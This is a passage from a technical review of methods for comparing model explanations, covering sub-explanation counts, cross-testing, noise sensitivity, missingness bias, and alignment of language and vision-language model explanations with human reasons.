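They then removed patches from each minimal set, one at a time, while the network kept at least half of its original confidence. They called the smaller sets sub-explanations and counted how many stayed above each of several confidence thresholds. Suppose a minimal set has four patches. If the network needs all four, removing any one destroys its confidence and there are no sub-explanations. If each patch contributes 23% of the original confidence, any three patches keep 69% and any two keep 46%, so the four possible sets of three are the sub-explanations at the 50% threshold.

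The table gives averages per image over 5,000 photographs. DeiT-S, PiT-S and Swin-T are transformers, and Swin-T applies attention within small windows of the image. ConvNeXt-T is a convolutional network that borrows design principles from transformers. Distillation here means training a network to imitate the outputs of a convolutional network.

| Network | Minimal sets | Patches per set | Sub-explanations at 50% |
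|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19 | 6.9 | 7.2 | 330 |
| ResNet-50 | 6.8 | 7.3 | 297 |
| ResNet-50, newer training (C2) | 11.0 | 5.9 | 569 |
| ConvNeXt-T | 10.3 | 6.1 | 5,360 |
| Swin-T | 8.9 | 8.0 | 7,268 |
| DeiT-S | 9.0 | 7.7 | 2,408 |
| DeiT-S, distilled | 10.2 | 5.8 | 468 |
| PiT-S | 7.9 | 7.5 | 3,862 |
| PiT-S, distilled | 10.1 | 5.9 | 334 |

Jiang and colleagues call networks with many sub-explanations compositional, because their confidence builds up from many parts and falls gradually as parts disappear. They call a network disjunctive if it needs only a few patches but can use any of several combinations. Both properties can help a network recognize partly hidden objects. Saliency maps cannot show this difference, because they don't record how locations combine.

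The averages probably reflect a minority of images. If the procedure counts each subset once, a set of six patches has at most 2⁶ − 2 = 62 sub-explanations, so ten such sets have at most 620. ConvNeXt-T's average of 5,360 must then come largely from images with much bigger minimal sets. Jiang and colleagues note that all the networks use similar features on many images. The counts also depend on the threshold. At 80%, DeiT-S has only 72 sub-explanations, compared with 58 for its distilled version and 194 for one of the newer ResNet-50s.

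### Normalisation and distillation

Jiang and colleagues changed the designs of ConvNeXt-T and Swin-T one element at a time to find out why these models had so many sub-explanations. They first reduced the area that each filter or attention window covers, then replaced the normalisation, the step that keeps a network's internal values in a standard range. Batch normalisation rescales each channel separately, using its average and spread over many images. Layer normalisation rescales the channels of one image together, and group normalisation does the same within groups of channels.

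| Version | ConvNeXt-T, accuracy | ConvNeXt-T, sub-explanations | Swin-T, accuracy | Swin-T, sub-explanations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, layer normalisation | 82.1% | 5,360 | 81.2% | 7,268 |
| Smaller area, layer normalisation | 81.3% | 3,090 | 81.1% | 4,276 |
| Smaller area, group normalisation | 82.0% | 7,477 | 81.1% | 7,039 |
| Smaller area, batch normalisation | 80.8% | 673 | 80.6% | 943 |

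The second and fourth rows allow a direct comparison of the two explanations. Going from Swin-T, which uses attention, to ConvNeXt-T, which uses convolution, divides the count by 1.4 with either type of normalisation. Going from layer to batch normalisation divides it by 4.6 in ConvNeXt-T and 4.5 in Swin-T. The difference between convolution and attention therefore explains little of the gap between ResNet-50, which uses batch normalisation, and the transformers, which don't.

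Distillation has an equally large effect without any such design change, cutting the count from 2,408 to 468 for DeiT-S and from 3,862 to 334 for PiT-S. Comparing ResNet-50 with a distilled DeiT-S would suggest that convolutional networks and transformers behave much alike, while comparing it with the ordinary DeiT-S would suggest the opposite.

Chance is unlikely to explain these results. In three runs each, the ordinary DeiT-S averaged 3,731 sub-explanations with a standard deviation of 1,257, and the distilled version averaged 432 with a standard deviation of 65. A t-test on so few runs gives a p-value of about 0.045, which is modest evidence, but PiT-S shows the same effect. Jiang and colleagues report no repeated runs for the normalisation variants, but their reduction is almost identical in two different networks and much larger than the variation between runs of DeiT-S.

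It is less clear that the count measures a way of reasoning, because it also depends on how confident a network is. Doubling all the logits never changes which class ranks first, but it can greatly change the count. Suppose an image has twelve useful patches, each of which raises the correct class's logit by 1, while the other 999 logits stay at 0.

| | Original logits | Doubled logits |
|---|---|---|
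| Patches in a minimal set | 10 | 5 |
| Fewest patches that keep half the confidence | 7 | 4 |
| Sub-explanations per minimal set | 120 + 45 + 10 = 175 | 5 |

The first network looks compositional and the second looks disjunctive, yet they agree on the label for every image. Jiang and colleagues found that a few channels dominate the last layers of networks with batch normalisation, which could make these networks combine evidence differently, give them more extreme confidence, or both. Rescaling each network's logits until its confidence matches its accuracy, then repeating the count, would help to distinguish these two effects.

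*Contour Integration Underlies Human-Like Vision* (2025) also found little difference between convolutional networks and transformers on pictures made of dots or short line segments. Among models trained only on ImageNet's standard 1,000 classes, convolutional networks averaged 32.49% accuracy and transformers 31.24%, a difference that was not significant (p = 0.11). Convolutional networks were 10.1 percentage points more accurate on segments than on dots, and transformers were 7.8 points more accurate. The difference between these two gains (p = 0.016) missed the study's significance threshold of 0.01 but would have met the usual 0.05.

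### Cross-testing

Sub-explanation counts show how a network combines evidence but not whether two networks use the same evidence. For this, Jiang and colleagues used cross-testing, in which one network's map determines the order of insertion for another network. They made the maps with iGOS++, which searches for a small region that strongly affects the class probability. They normalised each insertion score s as

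(s − b) / (t − b)

where t is the tested network's average confidence on the original images and b its average confidence on fully blurred ones.

| Network tested | ResNet-50's map | ConvNeXt-T's map | Swin-T's map | DeiT-S's map | Distilled DeiT-S's map |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.93 | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.84 |
| ConvNeXt-T | 0.82 | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.82 |
| Swin-T | 0.82 | 0.75 | 0.94 | 0.79 | 0.84 |
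| DeiT-S | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.85 | 1.01 | 0.95 |

Each network responds best to its own map, and Jiang and colleagues conclude that the families use different features. But iGOS++ tunes each map to the network it explains, so even a second run of the same architecture should respond less well. Swin-T scored 0.94 with its own map, 0.87 on average with maps from other Swin-T runs (standard deviation 0.05), and 0.82 with ResNet-50's map. Most of the drop from 0.94 to 0.82 therefore also occurs between runs of Swin-T. The evidence that the families use different features is stronger when ResNet-50 is tested with another family's map. Maps transferred between runs of a newer ResNet-50 scored 0.89, with a standard deviation of only 0.01, whereas ConvNeXt-T's map scored 0.72 on the standard ResNet-50.

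ResNet-50 responds better to the map from the distilled DeiT-S than to the map from the ordinary DeiT-S, which suggests that distillation changes which regions a transformer uses. Normalisation has a smaller effect. When batch normalisation replaces layer normalisation, ResNet-50's score rises from 0.77 to 0.82 with maps from the smaller-area version of Swin-T, but only from 0.72 to 0.74 with maps from the smaller-area version of ConvNeXt-T. The same replacement cut the sub-explanation count by almost 80% in both networks, so a network's reaction to missing patches can apparently change greatly without an equally large change in the regions it uses.

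Jiang and colleagues repeated cross-testing with Score-CAM and describe the trends as similar. However, Score-CAM evidently explains ConvNeXt-T and DeiT-S less well than it could, because both had better insertion scores with VGG19's map than with their own. ConvNeXt-T scored 0.75 with VGG19's map and 0.63 with its own, and DeiT-S scored 0.76 and 0.66. ConvNeXt-T's deletion score, for which lower is better, was also better with VGG19's map, at 0.30 against 0.41. A gap in alignment between these two networks and VGG19 would partly reflect this weakness in Score-CAM.

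As a quick check on whether the families differ in useful ways, Jiang and colleagues averaged the predictions of ConvNeXt-T, Swin-T and a newer ResNet-50. The averaged predictions were 82.9% accurate, against 82.1% for the best of the three models. Averaging three runs of one architecture often improves accuracy too, so the two gains would have to be compared before this one could count as evidence of different reasoning.

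*I Am Big, You Are Little; I Am Right, You Are Wrong* (Kelly, Chanchal and Blake, 2025) compared the minimal sets of pixels sufficient for a model's classification and found that their size and position differ between architectures. ConvNeXt and EVA models differed most from the rest. Misclassified images had larger sets than correctly classified ones. *Learn to Rank* (2026) trained a separate network to produce explanation maps for one vision transformer, then used it on another without retraining. On correctly classified ImageNet photographs, the faithfulness of these maps dropped less than that of maps optimised image by image, so at least these two related transformers seem to use much of the same evidence.

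### Noise in the foreground and background

In *A Comprehensive Study of Image Classification Model Sensitivity*, Moayeri, Pope and colleagues (2022) added noise instead of removing pixels and compared the results with alignment scores for the same networks. They built RIVAL10, a dataset of about 26,000 ImageNet photographs in ten classes, with every object outlined. They froze pretrained networks, most of them trained on ImageNet, and trained only a new final layer on RIVAL10. All the networks were more than 90% accurate.

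For each test image, they added random noise either to the object or to the background, at seven strengths and ten times per strength. If a_fg is the accuracy with noise on the object, a_bg the accuracy with noise on the background, and ā their average, the relative foreground sensitivity is

RFS = (a_bg − a_fg) / (2 min(ā, 1 − ā))

The denominator of RFS is the largest gap possible for the average of the two accuracies. For example, accuracies of 0.8 with a noisy background and 0.6 with a noisy object average 0.7. The largest gap with that average is 0.6, between accuracies of 1.0 and 0.4, so RFS is 0.2/0.6 = 0.33. A positive value means that noise on the object lowers accuracy more than noise on the background. Without this correction, networks that withstand all noise well, or fail with any noise, would seem to treat the two regions alike.

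Training had a large effect on RFS. Adversarially trained ResNets had the lowest RFS, far below that of ordinary ResNets. SimCLR, a ResNet-50 trained without labels to match altered versions of the same image, had the next lowest. Among transformers, DeiTs had much lower RFS than ViTs, which were trained on more images with less augmentation. RFS also depended on architecture. As the noise grew stronger, it rose for transformers but stayed roughly constant for ResNets.

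Adding the same amount of noise to each pixel changes a large region more in total than a small one, so Moayeri and colleagues repeated the test with the same total amount of noise in each region. They found nearly identical trends.

The networks' Grad-CAM maps had similar average IoU with the object masks, despite the large differences in RFS. Adversarially trained ResNets had high alignment, although they were the most sensitive to backgrounds relative to objects. The printed formula for IoU doesn't subtract the overlap from the denominator, so if the code follows it, differences between networks look smaller than they are. But Moayeri and colleagues found no consistent separation of the networks with four other alignment measures either. The CLIP transformers were a partial exception, with consistently low alignment.

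The maps agreed better with the noise test about object classes. Both methods suggested that networks depend heavily on the background for ships and birds, and the maps with the lowest alignment highlighted water and twigs. In this study, alignment was useful for finding suspicious classes and images but not for ranking networks.

The low RFS of adversarially trained networks is consistent with the letter test by Srinivas and colleagues, because the letter did not help to predict the label, whereas many real backgrounds do. When Moayeri and colleagues replaced the backgrounds with grey, the adversarially trained ResNets and SimCLR lost the most accuracy, which supports the noise results.

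### Policies with identical behaviour

Researchers can prove that two models behave identically on all the inputs that matter when the problem is small enough, but they can rarely do so for image classifiers. In *Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, Gross, Betten and Spieker (2025) trained 100 neural networks to drive a simulated taxi, which has to complete five jobs without running out of fuel. All the networks learned from the same examples of optimal driving and differed only in random seed. Each network is called a policy because it chooses an action in every situation.

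For each policy, a verification program computed every situation the taxi could reach and what the taxi would do there. Of the 100 policies, 82 always completed the five jobs and behaved identically throughout. Gradient-based rankings of the ten input features nevertheless differed among these policies. Gross and colleagues then took five policies with different rankings and increased the number of jobs. The table shows each policy's probability of completing all the jobs.

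| Policy | 5 jobs | 6 jobs | 7 jobs | 8 jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.23 |
| 3 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.18 | 0.00 |
| 5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.00 |

They conclude that internal differences show up as different behaviour once conditions change. The first half of the experiment clearly shows that policies can behave identically under the original conditions but have different attributions. The second half doesn't show that the attributions predicted the divergence, because all five policies had different rankings, and policies with the same ranking might have diverged just as much.

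The missing control would be easy to add. Gross and colleagues list 21 policies in nine groups with identical rankings, so one could check whether policies from the same group stay together for longer. All 21 policies also rank the same feature first, the same one fifth, and fuel second or third. The remaining differences are small and could easily be unrelated to what happens after the sixth job.

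### Masked images and the training data

Blacking out or blurring half of a photograph produces an image unlike anything in most training sets. A network may then change its answer because the image looks strange rather than because it lost evidence. *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (Jain, Salman and colleagues, 2022) calls this distortion missingness bias and shows that it can differ greatly between architectures.

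One study removed patches of 16 by 16 pixels from ImageNet photographs. It painted the patches black for ResNet-50 and left them out for the transformer ViT-S, since a transformer can work with any number of patches. ResNet-50's answers shifted towards a few classes such as "maze", "crossword puzzle" and "carton", which suggests that it was classifying the pattern of black squares. Once a quarter of the image was missing, its answers had little to do with the picture. ViT-S mostly kept its original answer or gave a related one.

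This difference can make comparisons between maps uninformative. Jain and colleagues made maps with LIME and removed the regions that each map ranked highest. They tested a ResNet-50 and a ViT-S, each with its own map, a map from another run of the same architecture, a map from the other architecture and a random map. On the ResNet-50, removing regions changed the predictions at about the same rate whichever map was used, so a random map seemed as good as the network's own. On the ViT-S, removing regions ranked highest by its own map had the most effect, followed by the map from another run, while using the ResNet's map or the random map had little effect.

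The way of removing patches explains only part of the gap between the architectures, since ViT-S was still less affected than ResNet-50 when both had black patches. But *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (Sridhar, Xue and Wong, 2026) describes a vision transformer that detected a brain tumour in a scan, then classified the scan as healthy when irrelevant areas were blacked out and the tumour was left visible.

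The objection also applies to the sub-explanation counts. Jiang and colleagues chose a blurred background to avoid sharp edges, and repeated the count for four networks with a plain grey background.

| Network | Sub-explanations, blurred | Sub-explanations, grey |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 297 | 234 |
| LeViT-256, a distilled transformer | 254 | 235 |
| ConvNeXt-T | 5,360 | 769 |
| Swin-T | 7,268 | 1,374 |

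ConvNeXt-T and Swin-T still have the most, but the ratio of ConvNeXt-T to ResNet-50 falls from 18 to 3.3, so the size of the effect depends heavily on what fills the hidden patches. Normalisation could itself be a reason, because layer normalisation computes its averages from the masked image, while batch normalisation normally uses averages stored during training. The versions of ConvNeXt-T and Swin-T with batch normalisation also had insertion scores of 1.24 and 1.11 with their own maps. Scores above 1 mean that, on average over the insertion steps, these networks were more confident about partly blurred images than about the originals. Jiang and colleagues did not repeat the normalisation experiment with grey patches, which would be an obvious check.

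One remedy is to retrain the networks on masked images. When Jain and colleagues did this with half of the patches missing, ResNet-50's own map became clearly better than the others. But the retrained network is a different model, and it may no longer rely on the features being compared.

*Towards Improved Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2022) proposed another remedy, layer masking, which changes how a convolutional network processes hidden areas. It made ResNet-50 much more stable than black or grey patches did. The paper also found that the problem shrank greatly if the network's original training had included images with grey areas. Two models can therefore react differently to the same mask just because only one was trained on images with similar areas.

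*Activation-Deactivation* (Chanchal, Kelly and Chockler, 2025) switches off the internal values that correspond to hidden pixels, which avoids having to choose a colour to cover them. With ordinary masking, no single colour was best across the three convolutional networks and three datasets tested. For some photographs, the pixels supposedly sufficient to recognise an animal contained no part of it. The new method improved the transfer of explanations from one network to another by up to 22%, which suggests that some apparent disagreement between networks comes from the masking. However, it works only for convolutional networks and can't fully separate hidden from visible pixels at the border of a hidden area.

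Sridhar and colleagues correct the network's output without changing its parameters. They replace the logits z with Wz + b, choosing W and b so that the corrected prediction for a masked image matches the original prediction for the complete one. This consistently reduced missingness bias on medical images, text and tables, and often worked better than retraining. A correction that uses only the logits can remove a general drift towards "healthy", but it can't restore evidence that the mask has hidden. Sridhar and colleagues point out that nobody yet knows how the bias varies with architecture and the variety of the data.

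The last option is to avoid masking. *Reliable Evaluation of Attribution Maps in CNNs* (2024) argues that deletion and insertion can favour poor maps because the altered images are so unusual, and proposes small perturbations instead. These keep the image closer to the training data, but they test only how the network responds to small changes. A network may barely react to a slight change in the railway tracks and still fail when the tracks are missing.

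## Studies of language and vision-language models

Prasad, Nie and colleagues (2020) made a similar comparison for text in *To what extent do human explanations of model behavior align with actual model behavior?*, four years before Bang and colleagues named explanation alignment. They studied eight models on natural language inference, in which a model decides whether a passage entails a statement, contradicts it or does neither. Their examples came from a dataset whose contributors wrote statements meant to fool a model. Contributors who succeeded explained in their own words why the label was correct and why they thought the model had failed.

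Prasad and colleagues used three methods to turn each explanation into a score for every input word. The simplest marks the words that also appear in the explanation, apart from common ones such as "the". For the second, they trained another model of the same architecture on both the input and the explanation, and used that model's attributions. For the third, three of the researchers marked the words they believed the contributor had in mind, but only for 60 examples.

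The model's own word scores are the absolute values of its Integrated Gradients for the correct label. If r is the correlation between the two sets of scores for one example, the alignment is

ΔA = tanh( average of [ arctanh r(own explanation) − arctanh r(another example's explanation) ] )

The arctanh makes the correlations easier to average, and tanh converts the result back. Subtracting the second term removes agreement that an unrelated explanation would also produce. Pairing a saliency map with the gaze map of a different image serves a similar purpose.

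The alignment scores below are for the 60 examples, all of which every model got wrong. BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA are transformers.

| Model | Accuracy on the task | Word overlap | Second model | Researchers' marks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 48.0% | 0.21 | 0.14 | 0.39 |
| BERT-large | 49.2% | 0.15 | −0.03 | 0.27 |
| RoBERTa-base | 50.5% | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.31 |
| RoBERTa-large | 55.4% | 0.02 | −0.01 | 0.21 |
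| ELECTRA-base | 52.3% | 0.15 | 0.09 | 0.33 |
| ELECTRA-large | 58.1% | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.20 |
| Recurrent network | 40.0% | 0.14 | −0.003 | 0.29 |
| Bag of words | 35.8% | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.04 |

BERT-base scored highest on all three measures, and each large transformer scored below its base version. Small size alone did not ensure high alignment, since the two simplest models also scored below BERT-base. With the bag-of-words model excluded, which ignores word order, the correlations between alignment and accuracy on these examples were between −0.09 and 0.04. Over all the examples that each model got wrong, however, alignment by word overlap rose with accuracy (r = 0.39).

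These scores measure plausibility, since they compare attributions with what people wrote. Prasad and colleagues also compared them with a behavioural test, HANS, which detects models that assume entailment whenever the first passage contains all the words of the second. Accuracy on HANS did not correlate significantly with any of the three measures. Prasad and colleagues suggest this is because HANS tests general rules, while the explanations concern single examples. The result is also consistent with the alignment scores not tracking reliance on word overlap.

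Scoring only wrong answers adds another ambiguity. Each explanation covers both the right reasons and the expected mistake, and taking absolute values removes the direction of each word's effect. A model can therefore score well either because it used the right words or because it made the mistake the contributor described.

The gap between base and large versions is better evidence about model size than most comparisons in this field, because it recurs in three families and each score averages five fine-tuning runs. But all five runs for a model start from the same published network, so each model still represents only one pretraining run. With three pairs, the two-sided sign test gives p = 2/2³ = 0.25. Differences between families are harder to attribute. RoBERTa largely keeps BERT's architecture but differs in both its training and how it splits words, so training may not explain the whole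 gap between them.

### Tokens and alternative reasons

Language models read tokens, which may be whole words or pieces of words. Two models can receive the same sentence as different lists of tokens, a difference with no close parallel between image classifiers that receive the same pixels. Different tokenization alone can change an alignment score, even when two models give the same total attribution to the word a person marked as important, such as "regatta" in "the regatta ended".

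| Tokens | Attributions | Human marks | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| the, regatta, ended | 0, 0.6, 0.4 | 0, 1, 0 | 0.76 |
| the, reg, at, ta, ended | 0, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.4 | 0, 1, 1, 1, 0 | 0 |

Summing the attributions of each word's pieces before comparing them with the human marks would remove this difference. The difference should matter little when comparing base and large versions, which normally split words the same way.

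Text also often contains several sufficient reasons for one answer. For example, either half of the passage "Ana stayed in bed all day and never left the house" contradicts the statement "Ana swam at the beach". If the annotator mentions only the bed, a model that relies on "never left the house" gets a low score even though its reason is equally good. An object mask of a dog is less prone to this problem because it covers the whole animal, including the face and the legs. Prasad and colleagues had one explanation per example and recommend collecting more. One could then score each model against the explanation closest to its attributions.

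### Correct answers from other parts of the picture

The same problem arises when models answer questions about photographs instead of naming objects in them. In *GLIMPSE*, Shen (2025) developed a saliency method for vision-language models, which take an image and a question and write an answer. The method multiplies attention weights by their positive gradients, combines the results across layers, and then averages over the words of the answer. Shen applied it to one model, the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL, and compared its saliency maps with human attention maps for the same questions.

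When asked what type of court a photograph showed, human viewers focused on the player, while the model's map highlighted the orange surface and the lines. The model correctly answered that it was a clay court. When asked whether people in a boat were going forward or backward, human viewers focused on the body of the boat, while the model's map highlighted the oars and the splash. The model was again correct. Its maps differed from the human maps in both cases, and Shen concludes that models can use different but sufficient visual evidence.

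The surface of a tennis court is a sensible basis for the answer, so a low score here would not indicate a spurious cue. It is less certain that the model used the surface, because Shen ran deletion and insertion tests over the dataset but does not report hiding the player and then the surface in this photograph. In those tests, the human maps did slightly better than the GLIMPSE maps. When Shen deleted up to 30% of the image, the area under the curve was 0.589 with the human maps and 0.617 with the GLIMPSE maps, where lower is better. For insertion, where higher is better, the figures were 0.502 and 0.424. On average, the regions people looked at predicted the model's behaviour at least as well as the GLIMPSE maps did, so some disagreements between the two may be errors in the GLIMPSE maps.

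The choice of saliency method also had a large effect. For this model, the rank correlation with human attention was −0.15 with an older propagation method, 0.17 when that method used only the last 12 layers, and 0.25 with GLIMPSE. An earlier study that used iGOS++ on other vision-language models found a correlation of −0.20 and concluded that such models attend to very different regions from people. Shen argues that the saliency method produced that result, which is plausible because changing the method shifted the correlation by up to 0.40 within a single model.

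But Shen also chose the GLIMPSE settings that gave the best results. Without the extra weight on later layers, its correlation with human attention was −0.17. A method tuned in this way cannot provide independent evidence that the model attends to the same things as people. The deletion and insertion tests are better support for GLIMPSE, because it beat the other saliency methods on both.

### Encoders, decoders and human gaze

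*Attention Alignment Between Humans and Vision-Language Models* compares architectures in a more controlled way. It pairs each of two image encoders, a convolutional network (ResNet-101) and a transformer (ViT-B/16), with each of two decoders, a transformer and an LSTM (an older type of recurrent network). All four combinations learned to write captions from the same data with the same training settings.

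The human reference is the gaze of 49 people looking at 200 photographs. One group described each scene, and the other said what a person in the picture was paying attention to. The model maps are the decoder's attention weights over a 14 by 14 grid. A score of 100% in the table means that a map matches a person's gaze as closely as two people's gaze maps match each other. The last two columns remove the effect of a general preference for the centre of the image.

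| Source of the map | Scene | Person's attention | Scene, centre removed | Person's attention, centre removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional encoder, LSTM | 89% | 89% | 54% | 68% |
| Transformer encoder, LSTM | 83% | 81% | 63% | 66% |
| Convolutional encoder, transformer decoder | 61% | 74% | 48% | 54% |
| Transformer encoder, transformer decoder | 48% | 57% | 36% | 52% |
| Average gaze on the other images | 94% | 74% | −3% | −2% |
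| Molmo 7B-D | 94% | 86% | 89% | 78% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 66% | 76% | 32% | 54% |

The choice of decoder explained nearly five times as much of the variation in the uncorrected scores as the choice of encoder. The LSTM still scores higher after the correction, although with the convolutional encoder its lead on scene descriptions is no longer significant (p = 0.055). The convolutional encoder's advantage is less robust. With an LSTM decoder, it reverses for scene descriptions and almost disappears for the other task. Before the correction, the average gaze on other images scored higher than all four trained models on scene descriptions, although it contains no information about the image it is scored on.

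The LSTM's attention is nearly uniform. Its entropy is about 99.9% of the maximum, so the weights on the 196 grid cells typically differ from their average by only about 10%. Human gaze was as concentrated as if it were spread evenly over 18 to 26 cells. Rank correlation ignores how much the weights differ, so an LSTM can score well by giving slightly more weight to the places people look at most. With weights this even, the decoder receives nearly a plain average of the whole image, and its caption may hardly depend on where attention is a little higher. However, the maps are averaged over all the words in a caption, so attention at a single word may be sharper.

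The researchers never hid the highlighted regions to see whether the captions changed, so their comparison of attention with gaze measures plausibility. Their conclusion about architecture also changed with the human reference. When they used the same maps to predict brain activity in people looking at photographs, the encoder had a clear effect and the decoder had none overall.

The models share the same data and settings, so these differences are easier to attribute than those in surveys of public models. Decoder size is still a confound, because the transformer decoders have about 27 million parameters and the LSTM decoders have 14 to 21 million. Each combination also appears to come from a single training run with an encoder pretrained on ImageNet, and the significance tests account only for variation across images and participants.

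The two large public models can't be compared in this way. Molmo and Qwen3.5 differ in data, training, architecture and the resolution of their maps, 28 by 28 cells against 8 by 8. For each task, the researchers selected the attention head (one of several attention units in a layer) that best matched human gaze, choosing from 784 heads in Molmo and 128 in Qwen3.5. They selected the heads on one part of the images and scored them on another, which prevents inflated scores. But a larger choice still makes it more likely that one head resembles human gaze, whether or not that head has much influence on the text.

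### The evidence for an answer and for its explanation

A language model can also explain its own answer, so researchers can check whether the answer and the explanation depend on the same parts of the question, without involving people in the comparison. *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* (Admoni, Amir and colleagues, 2025) does this for more than 85,000 answers and 428,000 explanations, collected as the Post-hoc Self-Consistency Bank. The main models are two versions of Llama, with 8 billion and 3 billion parameters, and the questions are multiple-choice.

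For a question x and an output y of n tokens, they explain the log-probability of the whole output,

log P(y | x) = Σₜ log P(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁), with t from 1 to n

Self-consistency is the rank correlation between two sets of attributions, one showing how much each token of the question contributed to the answer and the other showing how much it contributed to the explanation.

This is closer to measuring faithfulness than a comparison with human reasons is, but the attributions show which words influenced the explanation, not whether the explanation is true. Suppose a model picks an answer because one word in the question often appears with that answer in its training data. Its explanation may depend on the same word and still misstate why the model chose the answer.

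Admoni and colleagues used two attribution methods, LIME and a version of Integrated Gradients. The table shows the average over five explanations per question.

| Questions | 8B, LIME | 3B, LIME | 8B, Integrated Gradients | 3B, Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECQA | 0.185 | 0.223 | 0.417 | 0.387 |
| ARC-Easy | 0.124 | 0.197 | 0.464 | 0.456 |
| ARC-Challenge | 0.115 | 0.184 | 0.449 | 0.414 |

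On all three datasets, the smaller model looks more self-consistent under LIME and the larger one does under Integrated Gradients, though only by a small margin on ARC-Easy. Part of the reversal may come from the software, because Admoni and colleagues used a different implementation of the models for each method. The 8B model's accuracy on ECQA was 71.1% in one and 66.5% in the other, so the two implementations did not always give the same answers. Either way, the results do not establish which model is more self-consistent, or whether size or training is responsible.

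The methods also rank individual explanations differently. They ranked the same explanation best out of five in about 20% of cases, and their top threes overlapped by about 60%. Two unrelated rankings of five explanations would agree about as often, with the same best explanation in 20% of cases (1/5) and an average overlap of 60% (3/5) in the top three. Admoni and colleagues describe the methods' agreement as moderate.

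Self-consistency was almost unrelated to whether an answer was correct. With LIME, the average rank correlations for correct and wrong answers differed by at most 0.011 in any combination of model and dataset.

A training experiment shows that a model can copy the wording of an explanation without the dependence behind it. When Admoni and colleagues fine-tuned the 8B model to reproduce its own most self-consistent explanations, its average self-consistency on ECQA fell from 0.182 to 0.107. Training it instead to prefer the most consistent explanation over the least consistent one raised the average to 0.206. Human ratings of plausibility for models trained with such preferences barely changed, from 2.92 to 2.88 out of 3, so readers could not have seen the change in self-consistency from the text alone.

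The improvement largely disappeared when they measured it with an attribution method they had not used in training. They argue that the training did not just exploit quirks of one method, because cosine similarity, a second similarity measure, also improved. That is weak support, since both measures use the same attributions. If an attribution method is wrong in a consistent way, training can improve both measures without making the explanations more faithful.

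### Imitating a style of reasoning

Many language models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. In *Chain-of-Thought as a Lens*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) compare these steps with a reference chain that they describe as human-preferred. The model sees the reference chain for one question and must answer another question in the same style, with the same number of steps.

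For each pair of steps in a chain, a separate model estimates the probabilities p that one step entails the other, contradicts it or does neither. The entropy of the pair is

H = −Σₖ pₖ log₂ pₖ

Wang and colleagues rescale the entropies of all pairs in a chain to sum to one, then compare them with the rescaled entropies of the reference chain. The Alignment Score is 100 × (1 − D), where D is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two.

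The entropy measures how certain the relation between two steps is, not which relation it is. If one relation has probability 0.9 and the other two have 0.05 each, the entropy is 0.57 bits whether the likely relation is entailment or contradiction. A chain whose steps contradict each other can therefore match a reference whose steps follow logically.

The published results also do not match the formula. A chain with one step and a conclusion has only one pair, so its rescaled entropy is always 1 and its score should always be 100. Wang and colleagues report averages between 75 and 82 for such chains, so their software evidently computes something other than this formula.

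A strong language model wrote the reference chains, another model ranked them, and people checked about 5%. The score therefore measures how well a model imitates an approved form of reasoning. This is closer to plausibility than to faithfulness, because the score doesn't test whether the answer depends on the steps.

Across eight models, the average score correlated with results on three standard benchmarks, with coefficients between 0.83 and 0.88. Wang and colleagues take this as evidence that the score tracks reasoning quality. Among newer models, however, the relationship is hard to see. On three-step chains, the small Qwen3-4B scored 78.4 and GPT-5 scored 78.6, although their accuracies were 89.3% and 94.5%. The much older GPT-3.5-turbo scored 78.5.

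Choosing the highest-scoring chain from several attempts, instead of using a majority vote, raised the average score by 8.0 points but accuracy by only 0.6 percentage points. A model's chains can evidently come much closer to the preferred form with little effect on its answers. The eight models also differ in size, data, architecture and training, and their developers have not published some of these details. The five reported runs repeated only text generation, not training, so they do not help determine whether differences between models come from architecture or training.

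### Agreement with experts

Specialists may want an explanation to use the criteria of their field. In *T-FIX*, Havaldar, You and colleagues (2026) treat agreement with experts as separate from both plausibility and faithfulness. Their benchmark has 700 examples from seven tasks, which include predicting sepsis from health records, classifying supernovae and recognising emotions in online comments. For each task, a language model drafted a list of criteria from the literature and experts corrected it. One criterion for sepsis is an age over 65.

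GPT-5-mini then splits an explanation into claims and compares them with the criteria. Each claim gets 1 if it fully matches a criterion, 0.5 if it partially matches one and 0 otherwise, and the explanation's score is the average. For example, an explanation that correctly cites a patient's age of 72, refers only vaguely to a relevant symptom and adds two irrelevant observations would score (1 + 0.5 + 0 + 0)/4 = 0.375.

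These are some results for models that Havaldar and colleagues tested in January 2026, with a plain request for an explanation.

| Model | Emotion | Cardiac arrest | Sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Pro | 0.906 | 0.539 | 0.425 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.916 | 0.675 | 0.376 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.888 | 0.315 | 0.511 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.900 | 0.337 | 0.562 |

Even the two medical tasks rank the models in nearly opposite orders, so the scores are not evidence of a general tendency to reason like a doctor. The scores also depend on the wording of the prompt. Telling GPT-5.2-Pro to question its own reasoning lowered its emotion score from 0.906 to 0.726, whereas the six models differed by at most 0.05 on that task with the plain prompt. Neither architecture nor training can explain the drop, because the model's weights did not change. The gaps between models can't be attributed to one design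 choice either, because the models come from different companies and differ in many undisclosed ways.

Havaldar and colleagues found mostly weak or insignificant correlations between agreement with experts and accuracy, and suggest that today's best models do not appear to rely on expert reasoning. The agreement scores cannot establish this because they measure only what the models wrote. A model can apply an expert criterion without mentioning it, or recite it from a textbook after reaching its answer another way.

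With health records, researchers can test fairly directly whether a model relies on the details it cites. If a model cites a patient's age of 72, a researcher can change the age to 37, leave the rest of the record alone and rerun the prediction. A model that relies on age should usually lower its estimate of the risk. Researchers could then compare the size of this change across models to see whether those that cite age more often also depend on it more. Such edits can produce unlikely patients, just as masking produces unlikely photographs, so the altered values should fit the rest of the record.
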